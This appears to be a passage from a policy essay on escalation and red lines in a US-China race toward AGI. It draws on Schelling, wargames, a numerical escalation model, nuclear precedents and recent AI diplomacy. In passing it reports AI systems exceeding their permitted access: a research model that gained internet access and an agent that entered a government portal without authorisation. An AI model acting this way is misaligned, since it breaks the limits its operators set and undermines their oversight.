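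Several of the designs also decide the most important events in advance. Players in Robot Insurgency can't prevent the first attack, and whatever they recommend, they learn in the second turn that a rogue AI was behind it. This suits an exercise meant to find out what a government would need after a disaster. But it provides no evidence about escalation drift, because players who can't affect how the crisis grows can't show whether they would have let it grow. Intelligence Rising gives players much more freedom, but its designers built in their expectation that AI would create new problems faster than governments could solve them.

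Nobody has coded the records of AI exercises for why players held back. Ludvik could dispute Pauly's coding because Pauly had set out his categories and applied them game by game. RAND's notetakers sort players' remarks by what the government should prepare. If a player said "we can't bomb that, it's on Chinese soil", the notetakers might record it as a request for better cyber weapons and leave out the reason for the restraint.

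Existing records may already allow a better comparison. RAND has notes on every session, and Intelligence Rising has a form for facilitators to rate eleven themes, including agreements, military threats and cyber operations. A researcher with access to both could check whether anyone in each game proposed a limit, whether another player recognised it, and whether anyone had a reason to cross it and what they said when they decided. The third question matters most, because games in which no one had a reason to cross a limit, like some of Pauly's, would otherwise inflate the count of restraint.

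### The exercise that CNAS still wanted

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published recommendations for competing with China over AGI. One was to run a game to find out what might prompt the United States to intervene against a Chinese AGI effort and what form the intervention could take. Two Moonshots had asked American players to respond to such an effort, but its published findings do not include what would have made them intervene.

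CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. An exercise could use these phases as its turns. But CNAS also warns that they may blur together if AGI's arrival is neither discrete nor observable, two of the properties a clear line needs. Announcing each phase to the players would therefore create the clear line whose existence the game was supposed to test.

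An exercise would be more informative if the organisers gave an American team and a Chinese team separate, incomplete intelligence about each other's laboratories and never told them which phase they were in. Before play, each team would secretly write down what would make it attack and what it expected would make the other team attack. The organisers could then compare the four answers, as Schelling compared the lines his players drew on a map.

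## Does the lack of clear lines make escalation easier?

If the teams' secret answers in such an exercise did not match, each team would be approaching a limit without knowing where it was. It seems natural to expect more wars as a result, though some steps in that reasoning are weaker than others.

Without clear lines, the side that is escalating never reaches a step that forces it to decide whether to stop. Good Authority's *'Salami tactics' in the East China Sea* (2013) quotes Schelling's illustration of a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, which is not really "in". He stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. They have trouble stopping him because there is "no sharp qualitative division between a minor transgression and a major affront". Schelling's child acts deliberately, but his parents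 would have the same trouble with one who drifted out without thinking.

Each side has to guess what the other will tolerate, and silence is hard to interpret. A government that says nothing about a corrupted training run may have accepted it, may not have noticed it, or may be preparing its reply. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) report some indication that crises are most prone to escalate early on, when each side is still signaling its red lines through its opening moves. This fits the idea that not knowing the other side's limits is dangerous. Another explanation is that the most reckless governments escalate early, leaving the careful ones in the later stages.

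Once the two sides are fighting, they have no obvious place to settle. Proud Prophet best illustrates this danger, but players can also foresee it and refuse to start fighting, as they did in EPSILON 72.

The first step in the argument has the least evidence. Most players in the cyber games held back even though they faced no clear line.

### Is the time before AGI the most dangerous?

Sarah Kreps, the political scientist who studied cyber firebreaks with Schneider, makes a version of this argument about AI as a whole. Her paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks the greatest danger comes in a "pre-AGI zone", when governments don't know their rivals' AI capabilities, intentions or thresholds. A government that can't tell defensive from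 offensive work will assume the worst, and may strike before it falls behind.

Kreps concludes that a faster race could be safer, as long as rivals can watch each other's progress, because it would shorten the period of uncertainty. AGI might then help keep the peace, for example by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the danger comes from speed. Companies in a hurry cut corners on safety. Automated weapons could fight a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can intervene. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information.

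Both appeal to the early Cold War. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Brundage replies, in effect, that they left that period slowly. Ideas such as mutual assured destruction, and the diplomacy that went with them, took years to develop, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. The history supports Brundage's argument better, because the superpowers did not become safer by rushing through the uncertain years, and some of what they learned came from the crises.

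Kreps's case also depends on openness. She assumes governments can follow a rival's test results and computing capacity, but admits that a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides may end up worse off. The collection's editors suggest that the dispute may depend on whether competition makes openness less likely. Anthropic invited METR's evaluators in but still made cuts to their review, which is a bad sign for openness.

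Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people, and progress in 2026 has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. So the ambiguous period may well be short, as Kreps hoped, but the openness that was supposed to make a short period safe is missing.

### A model with ten steps

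A small model with invented numbers illustrates how the same uncertainty can make one government cautious and lead another into a war.

A state can take up to ten steps against a rival. The rival will retaliate at one of them, and the mover knows only that each is equally likely. The first step therefore carries a 10% risk of retaliation, and the first five together carry a 50% risk. If the mover takes five steps and the rival doesn't retaliate, only five steps remain at which it could, so the sixth carries a 20% risk. The two right-hand columns change one assumption, so that the mover sees an even chance that the rival will never retaliate.

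| Step | Risk at this step, if reached | Chance of a clash by now | Risk at this step, if the rival may be bluffing | Chance of a clash by now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 13% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| 5 | 17% | 50% | 6% | 25% |
| 6 | 20% | 60% | 7% | 30% |
| 8 | 33% | 80% | 8% | 40% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 9% | 50% |

How far the mover goes depends on how much it would lose in a clash. In the basic version, the odds against a clash at step *k* are 10 − *k* to 1. If every step gains the same amount, step *k* is worth taking only if the mover would lose less than 10 − *k* times that amount in a clash. A mover that would lose 20 times the amount never takes the first step. A mover that would lose 4.5 times the amount plans to take five steps and accepts an even chance of a clash before it stops.

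If both sides instead know where the rival will retaliate, the mover stops one step before that line and they never clash. But even the most cautious mover, who would not advance at all against a hidden line, now advances by 4.5 steps on average if the line is equally likely to be anywhere. The bolder mover gains too, since with the line hidden it could expect only 3.5 successful steps, along with the even chance of a clash. A known line therefore prevents a clash, but the rival gives up everything short of the line.

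The right-hand columns show how a mover gets trapped. Each quiet step is some evidence that the rival is bluffing. After nine of them, a mover who began at even odds would be 91% sure of a bluff and would put the risk of a clash at the tenth step at 9%. No single step looks very dangerous, but taking all ten carries a 50% chance of a clash. A mover whose loss from a clash would be nine times its gain from a step would take every one of them. If it had known that the rival had a limit, it would have had nothing to gain from even the first.

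In an AI crisis, both sides may take steps against each other. If each takes five, and their hidden limits are unrelated, the chance that they avoid a clash falls to 25%.

Early steps are the safest in the basic model, but Beardsley and Wilkenfeld suggest the reverse about real crises. A defender may also want early steps to be riskier than they are in the model. Good Authority reports that Schelling suggested building a reputation for sometimes punishing a minor offence at random. That would deter a mover who was counting on a safe start, but it would occasionally mean fighting over something trivial.

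### What clear lines cost

Real states look for ways around a known line, whereas a mover in the model stops when it meets one. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes a crisis as a contest between a challenger who wants to gain something by fait accompli and an opponent who sets red lines to prevent it. A fait accompli is a limited gain that a state takes without permission, betting that the victim will let it go. The main example in *Advancing without Attacking* (Altman, 2018) is the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49. The Soviet Union closed the land routes into West Berlin, and the Western allies flew supplies in. Each side put the other under great pressure but left it to the other to fire first. Both respected the line against open force throughout, but it did not prevent the confrontation.

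Players in crisis games expected the same sort of manoeuvre. A participant in the early games recalled, in an account held by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, a very strong tradition that American and Soviet troops should never shoot at each other. People therefore found it much easier to imagine the Soviet team confronting the Americans with East German troops, which would allow fighting to begin without anyone crossing that line.

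The data on territory don't fully support either view. Altman finds that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous stretch of border or an island between two countries. So unclear lines do seem to encourage advances. But he also finds that grey areas make it easier to gain something without provoking a war. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence in the 21st Century?* (Altman, 2018), he counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and only the one in the Falklands led to war.

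On that record, blurred lines lead to more small advances, but each advance is less likely to lead to war. We can't draw a firmer conclusion without knowing how often states left grey areas alone. Most of those islands were also places the victim could do without, and a government may not feel that way about a lead in AI.

Nuclear programmes are a closer parallel. Altman and Miller studied the red lines that governments set to stop other countries from getting the bomb, such as bans on enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. Each leaves a gap that the other side can exploit. If a government forbids only testing, its rival can build a weapon without testing it. A red line at fully autonomous AI research would have the same defect, since a laboratory could automate everything short of that.

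A declared line also commits the leader who declares it. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. When the Syrian government used them on a large scale the next year, he faced a choice between a war he didn't want and appearing to have bluffed, until the threat of air strikes helped bring about a deal to remove Syria's declared stockpile. Nigel Gould-Davies, a former British diplomat, thinks the red line metaphor is misleading, because what a state says it won't accept, and even what it believes it won't accept, can change radically and quickly. If so, a government that treats a rival's red line as fixed may give in to a threat the rival has already abandoned.

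### Schelling's Berlin memo

A clear line also lets a desperate government do something dramatic by crossing it. Schelling explained how in a July 1961 memo on nuclear strategy, written when Kennedy was deciding how to respond to Soviet threats to West Berlin. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) quotes the memo at length. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, noted that it made a "deep impression" on the president.

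West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and the Western allies could not win a conventional battle for it. Schelling thought an early threat of all-out nuclear attack was not credible. He also saw little point in using nuclear weapons to win the battle, since the fighting would either pause or escalate into general war. He wanted any nuclear strike to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy", and he wanted the government to plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", in which destroying the target was incidental to the message. Gavin takes this to mean that the United States should be ready to explode a nuclear weapon on Soviet territory to show its resolve, presumably once it was losing the conventional fight.

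The plan needs a clear nuclear threshold. Schelling recommended that threshold as a place to stop, but the first explosion would also have drawn its force from crossing it. He seems to have accepted this, since he wrote in *Arms and Influence* that a coercive attack on China might be serious enough to justify "the rupturing of our antinuclear traditions".

Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought the scheme was "a mug's game". If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, the Americans would reply with twelve, and eventually one side would decide to strike first with everything. Gavin adds that the Soviets might have mistaken a demonstration for the start of a general attack. A president who foresaw that would have had good reason either to launch a massive strike at the outset or not to use nuclear weapons at all.

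Nobody tried the plan, so it isn't evidence of how the Soviets would have responded. But the idea could easily apply to AI. A government that had failed to stop a rival's project by sabotage might bomb one data centre because everyone would recognise that as a drastic step.

### Deliberate ambiguity over Taiwan

These drawbacks are part of the case for leaving some things unclear on purpose. For decades, the United States has officially avoided saying whether it would fight to defend Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Chinese leaders therefore can't assume that the United States would stay out of a war, and Taiwanese leaders can't assume that it would rescue them if they provoked one by declaring independence. A firm promise to defend Taiwan would remove the Taiwanese leaders' doubt, while a firm refusal would remove the Chinese leaders' doubt. The United States also avoids Obama's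 problem because it hasn't said what it will do.

In the model, a policy of ambiguity deters a cautious mover. China has not invaded Taiwan, but it lacked the forces to do so for much of the time the policy has been in place, so the absence of an invasion is weak evidence that ambiguity deters.

Like the American threat over the power grid, the Taiwan policy is ambiguous mainly about the response, since an invasion would be unmistakable. In an AI crisis, governments would also be unsure which acts their rivals object to, so they wouldn't know what to avoid.

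Even over Taiwan, ambiguity works less well against smaller steps. Altman thinks planners should add the seizure of an outlying island, such as Kinmen, to the usual scenarios of invasion, blockade and bombing. He does not think announcing a clearer policy would solve the problem. Tripwires often work better. These are small forces, like the Western garrison in Berlin, that an attacker can't get past without killing some of them. But sending troops as a tripwire can provoke the rival it is meant to deter, and may itself look like a fait accompli.

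### When does uncertainty restrain?

Whether a hidden limit makes a government cautious or gets it into a war depends heavily on how fast the balance of power is shifting. Good Authority summarises two formal results. James Fearon showed that states can settle a series of small demands without war, as long as conceding them does not strengthen the challenger's future bargaining position too much. Robert Powell showed that taking more at once can lead to war. Seizing a village usually adds little to a state's ability to seize the next one, but an advance in AI research may help produce the next advance.

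Fear of falling behind also makes each step look more valuable. In the model, the cautious mover's loss from a clash is 20 times its gain from a step. If fear makes every step worth five times as much, the loss is only four times the gain, and the mover takes five steps instead of none, even though the uncertainty about the rival's limit is unchanged.

Whether anyone can undo a step also matters. Engineers can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy, so a government that has gone too far by corrupting one can stop, and its victim can repair the damage without punishing anyone. But nobody can usefully return a stolen model or revive a dead researcher. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) lists severe retaliation and a low chance of reversal among the conditions that make small advances attractive. Stealing a model from a nuclear-armed rival meets both conditions.

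Undisclosed limits restrain a state only if its rival can see what it does. Suppose a rival would retaliate at the fourth act of sabotage but discovers each act only after three more have occurred. By the time it responds, the saboteur has carried out seven and has taken the silence as permission. Hidden damage can also mislead the victim. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised it, and that both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

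Seeing more of what a rival is doing does not always calm a crisis. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that either superpower would start a preventive war over AI, partly because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think war would be much more likely if the other side's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. In that case, although it would help each government to see the other's sabotage, it might be disastrous if one saw the other's breakthrough.

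Early in an AI crisis, when the sabotage is repairable and neither side expects to lose permanently, uncertainty about limits is probably tolerable and may even restrain a cautious government. The argument that unclear limits let a crisis drift into escalation is much stronger later, once a government thinks its rival is about to pull away and most of what each is doing to the other is secret. The government then has the most reason to take another step, when it is hardest to tell how many of its steps the rival has already counted.

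## Can new lines be made for AI, and what could replace them?

Officials and the public took about two decades to create the nuclear threshold, though it now seems inherent in the weapon. Governments might create a line for AI in a similar way if they have enough time and something to base it on.

### How non-use became a tradition

In August 1945 there was no nuclear threshold. American bombers had burned dozens of Japanese cities with ordinary incendiaries, and many officials saw the atomic bomb as a more efficient way to do the same. That attitude lasted well into the 1950s. In 1955 President Eisenhower told reporters he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet". In the passages of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria excerpts, Schelling doubts that Eisenhower really felt this way, because the president was also willing to negotiate a suspension of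 nuclear tests.

Korea was the first war in which the United States had the bomb and a reason to consider using it. A shortage of bombs and allies' objections were major reasons it held back, but Schelling thought the precedent mattered whatever the motives. If American forces had used nuclear weapons there as a matter of course, people would have expected them in later wars. He pointed out that a government that wanted to be free to use them over Taiwan or Berlin would have had a strong case for using some in Korea without any military need, just to make them seem ordinary.

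By 1964 President Johnson could treat the record of not using nuclear weapons as a reason for restraint. He said, "For nineteen peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another," and called any decision to do so now a political one "of the highest order". Schelling added that those nineteen years were part of the reason the decision was so serious.

Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a government can strengthen or erode such a line through its words and actions. It erodes the line by insisting that a nuclear bomb is just another weapon, and could also do so by using nuclear explosives for earth-moving projects in poor countries or setting off real weapons there to train friendly troops. An agreement to suspend nuclear tests would strengthen the line, and he thought even discussing such an agreement at length might help.

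The United States did some of both. It developed nuclear explosives for digging harbours and canals, but it also began test-ban talks with the Soviet Union in 1958 and signed a partial ban in 1963. Schelling's appendix on nuclear weapons assumed that nobody had used one in war since Nagasaki, and in a 1980 preface he was thankful that this was still true.

Scholars disagree about what sustained the tradition of not using nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that it became a moral prohibition. Protest movements, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons made nuclear use seem abhorrent, until American leaders either shared the feeling or had to defer to it. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), thinks "taboo" is too strong a word for something that nuclear states still plan to do. He argues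 that governments hold back mainly because they fear the physical consequences of nuclear use and the damage to their reputation.

Pauly's crisis games fit Paul's account somewhat better, since players mentioned reputation far more often than ethics. The disagreement matters for AI because it affects who could make a new line. A public campaign might make one if Tannenwald is right, but if Paul is right, a campaign would work mainly by convincing governments that they would lose allies and standing if they crossed the line.

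On either account, the people who built the nuclear threshold could base it on an unmistakable event, a nuclear explosion, and Hiroshima had shown everyone what one could do. Nobody has seen an "intelligence recursion", and it would be much harder to recognise.

### A proposal that everyone has heard

Governments may not need to agree on a line in advance. Schelling imagines two people in a plane. One remarks idly that if he ever had to meet somebody on the ground below, he would head for the highest hill. The other thinks this is stupid, because climbing hurts his legs. Then the plane fails, and they parachute out and land apart. Both go to the hill, because it is the only place either has mentioned and each knows that the other remembers it.

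The reluctant parachutist couldn't have escaped the suggestion by rejecting it aloud, since that might only have proved he had heard it. He would have had to name another place. One side's proposal can therefore coordinate both sides, as the letter R did in Schelling's experiment, provided that everyone has heard it and there is no rival proposal.

Proposals for AI mostly fail the second condition, because there are so many that even someone who remembered them all in a crisis would not know which one others would choose. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. It gave examples, such as controlling nuclear weapons, copying itself without permission and carrying out mass surveillance, but left the choice to governments. Other groups have proposed limits on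 automated research or caps on training compute at several levels.

The campaign may still be useful as preparation. In Isegoria's excerpts, Schelling observes that standard-form contracts make it easier to buy a house because they leave less to negotiate. He also describes the United States following a convention it had not signed, because it wanted an understanding with its enemies quickly and the only choices were that convention or none. A short written list of AI limits might likewise help two frightened governments reach an understanding quickly, even if both had ignored the list until then. This would work much better if there were only one list.

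One proposal is that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Nobody has seriously proposed an alternative, such as letting AI decide on small nuclear strikes. The United States, Britain and France publicly committed to keeping the decision with people in 2022, and President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed this together in November 2024. It looks as if one side proposed the line and won over a rival, although China may have held the same view all along.

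Governments can also have a reason to avoid such preparation. Schelling notes that if a parachutist knows he and the other parachutist can find each other on the ground, he may be careless with the plane. A government that wants its rival to fear an uncontrollable war may therefore refuse to discuss how to control one. In an AI crisis, a state that relied on threatening sabotage might not want to reassure its rival that the sabotage would stop at a known point.

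### What the United States and China have agreed

By December 2026 the two governments had reached several understandings about AI, but had written down only some of them.

| Understanding | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| People control any decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Written summary of the leaders' meeting | Written summary of the leaders' meeting |
| An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | White House fact sheet | Government statement |
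| AI stays under human control (November 2026) | Trump's spoken remark that "joint guardrails" were needed | Xi's remark, in the state news agency's account |
| People take part in military decisions that use AI (November 2026) | A television interview with the Treasury secretary | None in the state news agency's account |

The 2024 understanding does well on most of Schelling's tests. It allows no exceptions, and it gains authority from its link to the nuclear threshold. But neither government can inspect the other's command system to check whether a person really decides. The promise would also be harder to keep in a crisis. In the International Crisis Wargame, some teams that feared losing contact with their nuclear forces planned to automate retaliation.

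The military understanding of November 2026 is much less definite. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in an interview the day after the leaders met in Shenzhen. Bessent first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

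"Any" is a stricter limit than "major". Under "any", an armed drone could not choose its own target, but under "major" it might be able to if the attack was small, and the two armies would have to work out how small. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves a machine's plan in two seconds. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

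The Chinese account of the same meeting, from the state news agency Xinhua, covers different points (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). In it, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control". Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI in general.

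Xi's sentence would apply to a model that escaped from a laboratory, but Bessent's might not. The reverse is true of an obedient weapon that chose its own targets. Each government could therefore keep the promise it remembers and still break the one the other remembers. Neither promise would stop a state from automating its own AI research or sabotaging a rival's.

The September agreement is better documented because both governments published nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due by November in the American version and in November in the Chinese one. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first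 between the two countries on AI under the Trump administration.

The two governments did not fully agree on a name for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese text says "AI", as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows the terms mean the same thing, but in a crisis, an official who took "super intelligence" literally might think that an accident with an ordinary model was not covered.

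Neither text defines an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation, and it is unclear whether Washington would tell Beijing about something like that. Schelling wanted rivals to settle the dull details of communication in advance, including who would send and receive messages, on whose authority, with what equipment, and who would take over if those people or facilities were gone. The published sentences on the AI channel do not specify any of this.

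The channel could still be valuable, and players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a similar one. It would be most useful after an accident, when both governments want to contain the same model. It would help less in a contest between them, since the teams in Proud Prophet had a hotline and did not believe each other. But a government could use it to make a one-sided proposal. If Washington sent a message naming a single limit, it would at least know that Beijing had received it.

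CBS News reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### Can a company's pause set a precedent?

Meanwhile, American companies have begun pausing some of their own work. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November, though no incident had prompted the decision, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its makers intend.

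The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay could still set a precedent, because a precedent doesn't have to change the outcome of the case that creates it. Schelling was unsure whether nuclear weapons would have been decisive in Korea, but he still thought the decision not to use them had shaped what people expected afterwards.

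OpenAI's halt is the better candidate for a precedent because other people can infer from it the rule that when a model gets out, training stops until the company has dealt with the problem. They could use that rule to predict what OpenAI would do next time, and they would notice if it kept training. A rule is harder to infer from Anthropic's delay because no event triggered it, it could as easily have lasted four or ten weeks as six, and nobody can say when another company should do the same.

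The companies' motives matter less than one might expect. OpenAI may have wanted to protect its reputation or avoid regulation, but the Americans also had practical reasons for restraint in Korea, where they didn't use nuclear weapons partly because they were short of bombs.

It matters more that these were companies and not governments. OpenAI's halt is evidence of what its managers will do after an accident, but it is little evidence of what the US government would give up in a confrontation with China. A precedent between rivals also requires both to take part. If a Chinese company stopped training after a similar accident and announced it, each government would have some reason to expect the same next time.

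Governments can also undo the effect of a pause by what they say about restraint. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that in the weeks before the September summit, Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Officials who believe that talk of slowing down is the other side's trick will probably see a pause as part of the trick. The language has since become less hostile, which by Schelling's reasoning has some value in itself.

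### Is there enough time?

All of this may be too slow. Nineteen years passed between the last use of a nuclear weapon and Johnson's remark, but OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A tradition of restraint grows when somebody has a reason to cross a line and visibly does not, so the number of such occasions may be a better measure than the number of years. Between 1945 and 1964, the United States went through at least seven crises in which it might have considered nuclear weapons: two over Berlin, two over the Taiwan Strait, and one each over Korea, Indochina and Cuba. That is one every two or three years. Accidents with AI already happen far more often, but a government rarely has anything to gain by letting one continue, so stopping it is a poor test of the government's restraint towards a rival.

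Bad precedents can form much faster. Both sides in the Iran war had apparently hit data centres within two weeks of each other. Schelling worried about setting bad precedents with nuclear weapons. He thought that if the United States ever used them to defend Quemoy (now usually called Kinmen), it should care less about the island than about the pattern it was setting for later wars. He compared this to a boy pulling a knife on his teacher, after which the original argument hardly matters. Similarly, a government that catches its rival corrupting a training run should worry less about the lost model than about what its response will lead both sides to expect next time.

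A line for AI also has to stay relevant while the tradition forms. A nuclear explosion in 1964 was the same sort of event as one in 1945, but better algorithms can make a compute threshold obsolete within a few years.

The fastest approach is probably to attach new promises to old lines, as Biden and Xi did with human control of nuclear weapons. The two governments could also promise not to interfere with each other's nuclear command networks. Players in the International Crisis Wargame planned such interference without seeming to notice how dangerous it was. The promise would be hard to monitor, since spying and sabotage can look alike. But both governments already understand why nuclear command is special, so they would not need nineteen years to learn it.

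### Doing without lines

Some strategists would put less effort into agreeing where a crisis should stop and more into making sure both countries could survive it. In Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also avoid using new AI abilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate anyone.

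Because promises alone would not create enough trust, Mazarr also proposes better intelligence on Chinese AI and enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. The plan centres on resilience. The United States would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society to keep functioning during cyberattacks and other disasters.

Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, so neither had to rush to attack. MAIM would have each side stand ready to strike first. He wants to restore the Cold War arrangement, in which an attacker expects the victim to survive and retaliate.

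Mazarr's plan still includes a line, "no attacks on each other's AI projects". Much like "no nuclear weapons", it sets the limit at zero, and it is simpler than any capability milestone or compute cap. It would work best against missiles. Covert sabotage could break it without anyone noticing, and the spying that Mazarr also recommends could look like preparation for sabotage.

The plan's other parts could also alarm a rival. Mazarr would hide and disperse AI infrastructure to discourage attacks, but Hendrycks and Khoja would take a fortified data centre as a sign that its owner was seeking dominance. A Chinese analyst looking at satellite photographs of a new underground site in Nevada could not tell whether its builders wanted to discourage an attack or achieve dominance. Hiding chips would also make it harder to verify a later agreement to stop training.

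A second proposal from RAND relies even more on resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War, when a country whose missiles could ride out a surprise attack had no need to fire them first. They propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep its later options open, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

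Much of this can begin without China's agreement, which is a great advantage over any shared line. It can also deter sabotage even if no line is shared. In the ten-step model of escalation, a state that would lose 4.5 times as much in a clash as it gains from a step plans to take five steps. If backups, spare sites and better security halve what each act of sabotage achieves, the loss becomes nine times the gain and even the first step is not worth taking. This holds even though the saboteur knows no more than before about where its rival would retaliate.

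Resilience has a weaker effect if the saboteur sees an even chance that the defender is bluffing and will never retaliate. The saboteur would then take all ten steps even if its gain were halved. The defender would have to cut the gain by more than three-quarters to make the first step unattractive. Resilience therefore works much better alongside a believable threat to retaliate, which is why Mazarr wants to preserve one.

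Both plans suit a country that can keep up with its rivals. Mazarr thinks the United States is unlikely to fall decisively behind, and Frelinger and Mueller assume it can counter what its rivals build. A state that has already fallen far behind could harden its power grid and data centres, but it could not be confident of surviving what came next. These plans would reassure such a state the least, even though it would have the strongest motive to attack.
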